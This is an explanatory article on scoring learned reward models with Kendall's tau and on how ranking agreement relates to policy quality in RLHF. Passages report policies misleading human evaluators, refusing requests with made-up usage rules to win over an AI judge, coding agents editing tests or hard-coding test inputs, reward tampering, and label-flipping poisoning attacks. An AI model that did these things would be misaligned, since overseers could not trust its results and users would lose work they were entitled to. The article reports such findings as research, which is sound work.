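# Evaluating Learned Reward Models with Kendall's Tau: Ranking Agreement and Policy Performance

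## Reward models, the true reward and the trained policy

A reward model is a learned function that gives behaviour a numerical score. Developers use one to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a tidy backflip. People compare examples of behaviour, a learning algorithm fits a score to their choices, and a second algorithm trains the system to produce behaviour that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Its success depends on how well the learned score tracks what people wanted. Researchers often check this by comparing how the reward model and a trusted standard rank the same behaviours, and Kendall's tau is a common measure of how far the two rankings agree.

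### Policies, trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the current room temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

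A trajectory is one complete run. Suppose the room passes through 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70 degrees. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the return, their total, is 3. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, and counting the first step as step 0, the return of this run falls to about 2.2. The same policy produces different trajectories on mild and freezing days, so researchers usually grade a policy π by its expected return *J*(π), the average return over the trajectories it generates.

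When the policy is a language model, the starting situation is a prompt and a whole response counts as a single action. The reward usually applies to the complete response, without discounting, so it equals the return.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train policies on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate or define it. Asking a person to reward every moment of training would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours, so they asked people about a small sample and used a model to score the rest.

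**Collecting comparisons.** Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, declared a tie or said they could not compare the two. They typically answered in three to five seconds. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour.

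**Fitting the score.** The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It treats every item as having a hidden strength and each observed choice as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two behaviours, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

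Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a trajectory, *r* is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. For a language model, developers usually take an existing model and add a small output layer so that it turns a prompt and response into one number.

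Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the penalty is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the penalty is about 2.13. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, which is one good reason to compare reward models by how they rank responses.

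Developers typically optimise a policy against a reward model in one of two ways, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. In policy-gradient training, the algorithm repeatedly samples behaviour, scores it, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

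Either method moves the output away from what the original policy would have produced. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model was trained on comparisons of only certain kinds of behaviour and may score unfamiliar behaviour inaccurately. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repetitive volleys. Their full method collected new comparisons as the policy changed.

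### True reward, policy regret and reward hacking

The true reward is the uncorrupted standard by which people mean to judge behaviour. Papers also call it the clean, ground-truth, golden or oracle reward. The labels, the reward model and the policy each need to be evaluated against it separately. Labels are good if they order behaviours as the true reward does. A reward model may fit its labels almost perfectly and still be wrong because the labels were false. A policy can perform poorly under a sound reward model if the optimiser failed. It can also perform well under a flawed one if the flaws concern behaviour that it never produces.

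Policy regret measures the damage at the end of this chain: how much true reward is lost by optimising the reward model in place of the true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for language models as

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

where *J* is the expected true reward, and the maximum and minimum run over all policies π′ within a fixed KL distance of the starting policy. If the best such policy earns 10, the worst earns 0 and the trained policy earns 7, the regret is 0.3. A regret of 0 means that nothing was lost.

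Nobody can search all those policies, so the researchers compute a substitute. They train one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward, with identical settings. They then measure how much true reward each policy gains over the starting policy, and divide the first gain by the second. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement on the starting policy, and a negative value means that training did harm. The paper calls this ratio policy regret, but higher values are better, so a positive correlation with accuracy is the desirable result.

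Reward hacking means raising the learned reward while lowering the true reward or leaving it unchanged. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions "hackable" if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the learned reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. If the learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are reversed in this way, even though the kitchen is still missing. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell by inspection whether it is.

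Hackability is a property of the rewards and does not determine whether a given training run results in reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this stricter standard, a policy that doubles its learned reward while its true reward stays the same has not engaged in reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a further rise in the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward.

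### Why researchers grade the reward model itself

The obvious way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and evaluate the policy, but this takes a lot of compute. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training fairly small language models against AI judges. A run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours on four machines with eight A100 processors each, and judges that reason before scoring needed another four machines. Measuring how well a judge agreed with the study's reference judge took 738 examples. A developer with ten candidate reward models can measure agreement for all ten far more easily than train a policy on each.

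A bad policy also does not show whether the reward model or the optimiser failed, as Wen, Lou and colleagues point out. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that people who judge rewards by training policies on them can end up tuning the reward to one algorithm or one version of the environment.

When a policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, either the reward or the optimiser may be at fault. To tell which, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained one policy for simulated robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both with the learned reward. If the badly behaved policy scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, that points to the optimiser, which missed behaviour that the learned reward scores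 more highly. This check requires access to the true reward.

### Hiding the true reward in a simulator

In a video game or physics simulation, the program computes the true reward at every step, and the experimenter can withhold it from the learner. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments this way. Whenever the learner queried for a comparison, a synthetic judge immediately chose the clip with the higher true reward. The learner received the choice but not the reward values. The experimenters later used the hidden reward to grade the policy.

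Hiding the reward from the learner takes some care. In the standard version of several robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the learner can infer from this alone that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings so that the comparisons were the only source of guidance. The setup is worth the effort because an experimenter who generates the labels can also corrupt a known share of them and measure the effect.

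Language models have no built-in score for a good answer, so experimenters use a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They label pairs of responses with it and train weaker reward models on those labels. Aouad and colleagues used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Such an experiment measures how well the small model recovers the large model's preferences, but not whether those preferences are good. In deployment, there is no reference reward to compare the trained model against.

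### Random noise and manipulation

Human labels contain mistakes even when annotators are honest, because comparisons can be hard, experts are scarce and annotators differ. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for some of these mistakes by making errors more likely the closer two behaviours are in quality. Christiano and colleagues added a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people also make mistakes on easy comparisons.

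Random labeling errors tend to average out. Suppose judges prefer the better of two responses 90% of the time, and 20% of all labels are then flipped at random. The better response still wins 74% of its comparisons, and with enough data its lead becomes clear. Now suppose the same number of flips all fall on one topic that makes up a fifth of the data, so that every label on that topic is flipped. The better response then wins only 10% of its comparisons on that topic, and more data of the same kind will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

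Manipulation is distortion in a particular direction, as in the second case, and it takes three forms. The simplest is systematically false labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker who finds the comparisons about a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of them, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a similarly limited attacker, who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add new comparisons.

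A policy can also influence its judge without any attacker being involved. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the true reward (whether a program is correct), the approval of a human evaluator with limited time, and the quick automatic score used in training. Evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training score rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, evaluators approved more programs, although correctness barely improved, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the new programs were partly wrong yet passed every test the evaluators thought to write. AI judges can be misled too. Liu and colleagues found policies that refused a request, justified the refusal with a made-up usage rule and then praised their own response, and the reference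 judge scored these responses highly. In such cases the reference ranking is itself unreliable, and a reward model can agree with it closely for the wrong reasons.

A policy can also alter the reward signal itself, which researchers call reward tampering. Textbook reinforcement learning rules this out by assuming that the reward the learner observes always matches the true reward (*REALab*, 2020). Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy might change the program that computes the reward, interfere with the feedback that trains it, or corrupt the information that it receives. For example, a thermostat would corrupt its temperature reading if it warmed its own sensor and left the room cold.

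Tampering differs from exploiting a badly specified reward and needs different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a more accurate reward model helps against exploitation, whereas tampering calls for more secure software, hardware and feedback. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad behaviour. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

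AI coding systems now provide everyday examples of both exploiting a reward and changing it. Their reward often comes from running tests on the code they write. The known hacks in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) include writing code that recognises the test inputs, which exploits the reward as it stands, and editing or deleting the tests, which changes the reward. A ranking comparison on stored examples would miss the second kind, because the original tests may still separate good code from bad. *Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, isolates the protected test files and restores them so that an agent's edits cannot affect its final score.

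## How Kendall's tau compares two rewards

The reward model and the true reward each assign a score to every behaviour in a stored set. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, compares the two lists of scores and gives a single number between -1 and 1. It uses only the order of the scores, so the two rewards do not need to share a scale.

### Counting pairs

Take any two behaviours from the set. The pair is concordant if both rewards put the same behaviour higher, and discordant if they disagree. A set of *n* behaviours contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *P* of them are concordant, *Q* are discordant and no scores tie, then

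$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a robot has produced five trajectories with these returns:

| Trajectory | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward model's return | 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Of the ten pairs, the reward model orders eight correctly and two incorrectly, putting B above A and D above C, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Two swaps, A with B and C with D, would correct its ranking. The number of discordant pairs always equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other.

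Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80%. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant. If the accuracy is *a*, the discordant share is 1 − *a*, and

$$\tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the model orders 75% of the pairs correctly, not 50%. Random guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, gives a tau of about 0.

Descriptions of tau in papers are not always reliable. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small model to score a robot's progress from camera images and a written goal. They write tau in an equivalent form:

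$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sgn}(x_i - x_j)\,\text{sgn}(y_i - y_j)$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two lists of scores, and sgn is 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each concordant pair adds 1 to the sum and each discordant pair subtracts 1. The sum runs over every pair, so the paper is mistaken when it states that tau considers only "consecutive pairs", meaning neighbouring steps of a trajectory. A trajectory of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them are consecutive.

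Comparing only consecutive steps instead of all pairs can change the sign of the result. Suppose the true reward rises over four steps and the reward model scores them 3, 4, 1 and 2. Two of the three consecutive pairs are in the right order, which would give a score of 0.33. Only two of all six pairs are in the right order, so tau is -0.33.

### Ties

Ties are common in practice. People often judge two clips equally good, and many graders record only success or failure. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, but the first formula above, which statisticians call tau-a, still counts it in the denominator. Tau-b adjusts for this:

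$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

*X*₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward model, and *Y*₀ is the number that tie only in the reference ranking. The calculation excludes pairs that tie in both.

Suppose a grader marks trajectories A, B and C as successes and D and E as failures. Four of the ten pairs now tie in the reference ranking. The reward model orders five of the other six correctly and one incorrectly (it still puts D above C). Tau-a is 4/10 = 0.40, and tau-b is 4/√(6 × 10) ≈ 0.52. The accuracy on untied pairs is 5/6, or 83%, which gives 2*a* − 1 ≈ 0.67. All three figures come from the same scores, so a reported tau means little unless the paper states how it handled ties. Even a model that ordered all six pairs correctly would reach only 0.60 on tau-a and 0.77 on tau-b, because it gives different scores to trajectories that the grader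 marked the same.

Ties in the reward model's scores can inflate tau-b. If the model had given A and B one score and C and D another, its two errors against the original true returns would become ties. Tau-b would rise from 0.60 to 8/√(10 × 8) ≈ 0.89, even though the model would still fail to order either pair. Tau-b is undefined for a model that gives every trajectory the same score, because the denominator is zero.

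*Robometer* (2026), which trains a reward model on videos of robots, uses tau-a and describes it as "robust to ties". It is robust in that a tie never counts as an error, but each tie still lowers the highest score a model can reach.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues based the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure for reward designers, on tau-b. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which one in each pair is better, or that the two are equal. The evaluator then computes each trajectory's return under a given reward function and discount factor, and notes which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is the tau-b between these two sets of judgements. The person does not have to compare every pair, and the evaluator does not need a true reward function. The same formula can also compare two reward functions.

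The ranked items can be single trajectories or gambles over them. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has -50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. These four items form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

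A useful measure should give the same score to rewards that differ only in ways that do not matter. Muslimani and colleagues prove that Kendall's tau does this for two common changes to a reward, assuming that trajectories never end and the discount factor γ is below 1.

**Positive rescaling.** Multiply every reward by a positive number α and add a constant β at each step. A trajectory with return *G* then has the return

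$$G' = \alpha G + \frac{\beta}{1 - \gamma}$$

The second term is the same for every trajectory, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order, so every pair keeps its order. Without the assumption about length, the order can change. For example, if a trajectory of 3 steps has an undiscounted return of 5 and another of 10 steps has a return of 4, adding 1 to the reward at every step changes the returns to 8 and 14, which reverses the pair.

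**Potential-based shaping.** Developers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, they choose a function Φ that assigns a value to each state, such as closeness to the goal. They then add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

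Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, so the new return is *G* − Φ(*s*₀). The returns of two trajectories that begin in the same state change by the same amount, so the trajectories keep their order.

If two trajectories begin in different states, shaping can reverse their order. A trajectory with a return of 10 falls below one with a return of 8 if Φ is 5 at the first trajectory's starting state and 0 at the second's. Muslimani and colleagues prove that every possible Φ preserves the order only if the compared items have the same distribution of starting states. For this reason, they fixed the starting state in their own sample of trajectories.

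### The size and position of errors

Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the reward model in the five-trajectory example gave B a return of 90 instead of 9. The order would not change, so tau would stay at 0.6. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, would fall from 0.81 to 0.41. Pearson correlation can therefore reveal a wildly inflated score that tau misses, but it also falls with harmless distortions, such as when a reward model orders everything correctly but stretches the differences at the top.

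Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so like tau it ignores the size of the gaps. It gives more weight than tau does to items ranked far from their correct position. The original reward model, with its two swaps of neighbours, has a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Another model might rank the trajectories B, C, A, D, E, which moves A down two places. That ranking also has two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.6, but its Spearman correlation is 0.7. Because the two measures use different scales, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 in one paper is not evidence of better agreement than a tau of 0.6 in another.

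Tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking the errors occur. Swapping the best two of five trajectories gives a tau of 0.8, and so does swapping the worst two. But mistakes among the highest-scoring behaviours can matter far more when the reward is used to choose the best response or train a policy.

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows how misleading this can be by comparing two rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages. One ranked pages by their number of incoming links, and the other used PageRank, which also considers the importance of the linking pages. Their top 20 lists were similar, but tau between the full rankings was only 0.75. Most of the disagreement concerned obscure pages, and tau was 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links.

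Two rankings can also have a high tau even when the top of one is nonsensical. Two measures of how close a page is to the rest of the network had a tau of 0.92. One put the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II at the top. The other gave very high scores to pages that were almost cut off from the network, and its top 20 included a remix album and a long run of lists of members of parliament.

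Vigna proposed a weighted tau in which some pairs count more than others. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use this version to compare language models, because they care most about identifying the best ones:

$$\tau_\omega = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \omega_i \omega_j \,\text{sgn}(x_i - x_j)\,\text{sgn}(y_i - y_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} \omega_i \omega_j}$$

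Each item has a weight ω, for example 1 divided by its rank in the reference. With those weights, swapping the best two of five items gives a weighted tau of 0.47, and swapping the worst two gives 0.95. The choice of weights reflects a judgement about which errors matter. Zouhar and colleagues mainly use steeper weights, 1 divided by the square of the rank.

### States, trajectories, responses and policies

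The ranked items can be single moments, complete trajectories, responses to a prompt or whole policies. Good agreement on one kind of item does not guarantee good agreement on another.

*Robometer*, for example, first measures whether the predicted reward rises over the frames of a successful video, using the Pearson correlation between the reward and time. It then uses tau-a to test whether the final predicted rewards put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.93 on the first test and 0.31 on the second. With comparisons and failed attempts added to the training, the scores were 0.94 and 0.64. A reward that simply rises with time does well on the first test, but it would also rise during failed attempts.

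The opposite pattern appears in *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method learns a separate reward model for each of several simulated teachers with conflicting aims, such as moving fast and saving energy. The paper compares it with FPbRL, which learns rewards for a fair compromise between the teachers. For each method, it reports the Spearman correlation between learned and true rewards over single states, and tau-b over the returns of trained policies.

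| Task | Method | Spearman over states | Tau-b over policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | LEMUR | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| Hopping robot | FPbRL | 0.648 | 0.933 |
| Running robot | LEMUR | 0.710 | 0.939 |
| Running robot | FPbRL | 0.512 | 0.567 |
| Closing a drawer | LEMUR | 0.520 | 0.359 |
| Closing a drawer | FPbRL | 0.085 | -0.167 |

On the hopping robot, FPbRL was much worse at ordering single states but just as good at ordering policies. Its small lead on tau means little because LEMUR trains only six policies, which form 15 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.13. The large gap in ordering single states is more informative.

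Per-state correlation and the ranking of returns can disagree because a return is a sum of rewards. Errors on single steps can cancel out over a trajectory, while a small bias that recurs at every step can add up and put trajectories in the wrong order. Shaping, for example, changes the reward at almost every step, so it can lower the per-state correlation without changing the order of returns.

Even the discount factor can affect the result. Adikari and colleagues also report the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which in their experiments differs from the tau in the table only in discounting later rewards. For FPbRL on the drawer task, discounting changed the value from -0.17 to 0.17.

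Ranking whole policies is a stricter test than ranking trajectories, because a policy's value is an average over its trajectories. Suppose a reward model scores each trajectory as the square of its true return. If no return is negative, the model orders all trajectories correctly, with a tau of 1. But suppose one policy always earns 6 and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their true averages are 6 and 5, but their average scores under the reward model are 36 and 50, so the model ranks the worse policy higher.

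Evaluators must also choose how to reduce a trajectory to one score. *Robometer* uses the final predicted reward, whereas *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) averages the predicted rewards over the whole trajectory. A trajectory in which a robot lifts a cup early and drops it at the last moment could rank high by the average but low by the final reward.

Some models compare two trajectories directly, without scoring each one. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a robot reward model that can make such comparisons, and it picked the successful trajectory over a failed one 95% of the time on average across ten tasks. Its accuracy was 92.6% when the successful trajectory came first and 99.3% when it came second, so its answers depended partly on order. When swapping the order changes the model's choice, there is no single ranking for tau to evaluate. The paper also warns that comparing whole trajectories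 well does not ensure that the model's separate step-by-step progress score will be useful for training.

For language models, the natural items to rank are responses to the same prompt. Since training fixes only the score differences within a prompt, a reward model may give every response to one prompt an extra 10 points. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true scores of 3 and 2, and two responses to another have 5 and 4. A reward model that adds 10 points to the first pair scores the four responses 13, 12, 5 and 4. Its tau is 1 within each prompt. If an evaluator pools all four responses, the model misorders every pair across prompts, and tau falls to -0.33. Averaging tau over prompts avoids penalising a model for offsets that don't change which response to a prompt is best.

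### Which behaviours go into the comparison

A reward model's tau depends on the trajectories used to test it, even after an evaluator has chosen what kind of item to rank. Krack and colleagues tested their model on ten expert and ten random trajectories for each task, and tau was much lower on the random ones. A robot acting randomly rarely makes progress, so its rewards stay low and their order depends on tiny differences. Expert trajectories move from low to high rewards, so they contain many pairs that are easy to order. The random trajectories are more relevant to training a policy from scratch, since such a policy behaves almost randomly at first.

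Tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47 when the model, trained only on opening a drawer, was tested on closing one. On expert trajectories alone, it fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. The true reward for closing the drawer is mostly all-or-nothing. It stayed at zero during almost all of the random behaviour, while the model kept predicting small changes.

Pairwise accuracy on the same test fell from 0.93 to 0.51. By the formula above, an accuracy of 0.51 implies a tau of 0.02, but tau was 0.47. Both figures can be right because they come from different pairs. Krack and colleagues computed accuracy across trajectories, leaving out pairs with almost equal true rewards, but computed tau within each trajectory, with a correction for ties. The formula only holds when accuracy and tau are computed on the same pairs and none are tied.

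Results can vary just as much between settings. *Grana* (2026) evaluated a robot reward model on the six parts of Robometer's test set, which cover different robots and laboratories. Without extra pretraining, the model's tau averaged 0.53 but ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, so the average would be a poor guide to its performance on any one robot.

What the comparison measures also depends on where the test trajectories come from. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) computes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on trajectories from training, which shows how well the learned reward ordered behaviour the policy had tried. *The Right Kind of Wrong* tests its reward models on 250 attempts by two robot policies that contributed no training data, which is a better test of whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar behaviour. People scored these attempts using partial credit.

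Small samples make tau noisy. To choose an AI judge for data-analysis reports, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, compared three judges with four human annotators. For each judge, they picked five reports spaced evenly from its lowest score to its highest, so the judges were tested on different reports. This spacing probably made the reports easier to order than a random selection. On one dataset, the strictest judge had an average tau of 0.55 and the moderate one 0.45. Five reports form ten pairs, so the four annotators together supplied 40 comparisons for each judge, and the difference in tau amounts to reversing two of them.

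The number of trajectories needed depends on the task. Muslimani and colleagues computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions in a simple grid world where an agent looks for food and water. They then compared the results from small samples with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. They chose trajectories with low, medium and high returns because a sample from one narrow region could miss errors elsewhere.

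A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairwise comparisons. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that Kendall's tau needed around 100 comparisons to be clearly better than chance at predicting which trained policies the judge would prefer.

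## What mathematics says about ranking and policy quality

A reward model can lead to the worst possible policy even when its tau is near 1, or to the best even when its tau is near -1. In other cases, tau predicts the gain in true reward quite precisely. How well tau predicts policy quality depends on where the errors fall, how far the optimiser searches, and whether it chooses between certain outcomes or between gambles. Small worked examples illustrate each of these conditions and show why researchers have built other measures of the difference between two rewards, some with guarantees about regret.

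### A single error at the top

Suppose a policy can produce 100 outcomes, with true values from 1 for the worst to 100 for the best. The learned reward scores 99 of them correctly but gives the worst outcome 101 points, the highest score of all. The only misordered pairs are the 99 that contain the worst outcome. Accuracy is 4,851/4,950, or 98%, and

$$\tau = \frac{4851 - 99}{4950} = 0.96$$

An optimiser that finds the highest score picks the worst outcome, so its regret is 1, the maximum.

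Now suppose the learned reward puts the best outcome first and reverses the order of the other 99. Only the 99 pairs that contain the best outcome are in the right order, so accuracy is 2% and tau is -0.96. The optimiser picks the best outcome, so its regret is 0.

The mismatch between tau and policy quality becomes more extreme as the number of outcomes grows. If a reward model ranks the worst of *N* outcomes first and orders the rest correctly, it reverses *N* − 1 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so tau is 1 − 4/*N*. With 1,000 outcomes, tau is 0.996, but the optimiser still picks the worst outcome. Therefore, no value of tau below 1 can guarantee low regret for every set of outcomes.

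Real optimisers search only some of the possible outcomes, so they often miss the error. Suppose best-of-*n* sampling draws from the 100 outcomes at random, with repeats allowed. The worst outcome appears among the draws with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, and the sampler selects it whenever it appears.

| Draws (*n*) | Chance of drawing the worst outcome | Average true value of the choice | Average with a perfect reward model |
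|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 82.8 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.0 | 99.4 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.7 | 100.0 |

The true value rises at first because a larger sample usually contains better outcomes. It peaks at *n* = 9 and then falls, although the reward model and its tau have not changed. The learned score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. A test on 50 random pairs would include the faulty outcome only once on average.

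A similar limit applies when a checker only accepts or rejects each answer, as when a program runs tests on generated code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random answer from those the checker accepts. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 14.5% of all answers, and only 10/14.5, or 69%, of those are correct. With two samples, the system succeeds 18.6% of the time, compared with 19% for a perfect checker. With 50 samples, it succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 99% for a perfect checker. The success rate levels off instead of falling because the system does not favor the highest-scoring mistake.

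If wrong answers are penalized, more sampling can do harm here too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this case with error rates measured for a small language model on programming problems. The best number of samples was three or fewer, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them, because each further attempt raised the risk of submitting a wrong program that passed the tests.

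### The right order with the wrong spacing

A learned reward can rank outcomes perfectly and still mislead an optimiser that has to take risks. Suppose the returns in Muslimani and colleagues' driving example are the true ones: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. A learned reward that gives these outcomes 1, 0 and -50 orders all three pairs correctly, so tau is 1.

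Now suppose the car succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. The expected returns of driving are

$$\text{true: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

$$\text{learned: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-50) = -4.1$$

Staying parked earns 0 under both rewards. Driving is worthwhile under the true reward when the chance of success exceeds 50/60, or 83%, but under the learned reward only when it exceeds 50/51, or 98%. Between these limits, a policy trained on the learned reward stays parked when driving would be better, and loses up to 8.8 points of true reward.

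This error makes the car too cautious. A reward of 100 for success would also preserve the order of outcomes, but the car would then drive whenever its chance of success exceeded one third. At a 50% chance, driving would have a learned return of 25 but a true return of -20.

Neither error would affect best-of-*n* sampling over finished outcomes, since it uses only the order of their scores. Policy-gradient training raises the average score, so it depends on the gaps between scores.

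Tau could detect the problem if the ranking included gambles. With the 90% drive as a fourth item, the two rewards order one of the six pairs differently, and tau falls to 0.67. But the result depends on which gamble is included. If the fourth item were instead a drive that succeeds 99% of the time, it would be worth 9.4 by the true reward and 0.49 by the learned one. It would rank between success and staying parked under both, so tau would remain 1.

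Agreement on every possible gamble would rule the error out completely. To see why, take any outcome between the best and the worst. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as that outcome. For staying parked, it is a drive with a 5/6 chance of success. If the learned reward had a different break-even chance, then any chance between the two would produce a gamble that the two rewards ordered differently. Full agreement therefore requires the same break-even chance *p* for every outcome *x*:

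$$r(x) = p\, r(\text{best}) + (1-p)\, r(\text{worst})$$

The true reward satisfies the same equation with the same *p*. The learned scores of the best and worst outcomes therefore determine all the others, and the learned reward must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In the driving example, if a crash scores -50 and staying parked scores 0, success must score 10. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard result about utility functions to explain how its measure works. The paper adds that a policy in a given environment cannot always produce every gamble, so agreement on all of them can be more than a developer needs.

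Gambles also matter for the cleaning robot whose learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. This incomplete reward never reverses the true order of two fixed choices of rooms, but it can when the robot acts at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a learned value of 0, while cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

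### Independent normal noise

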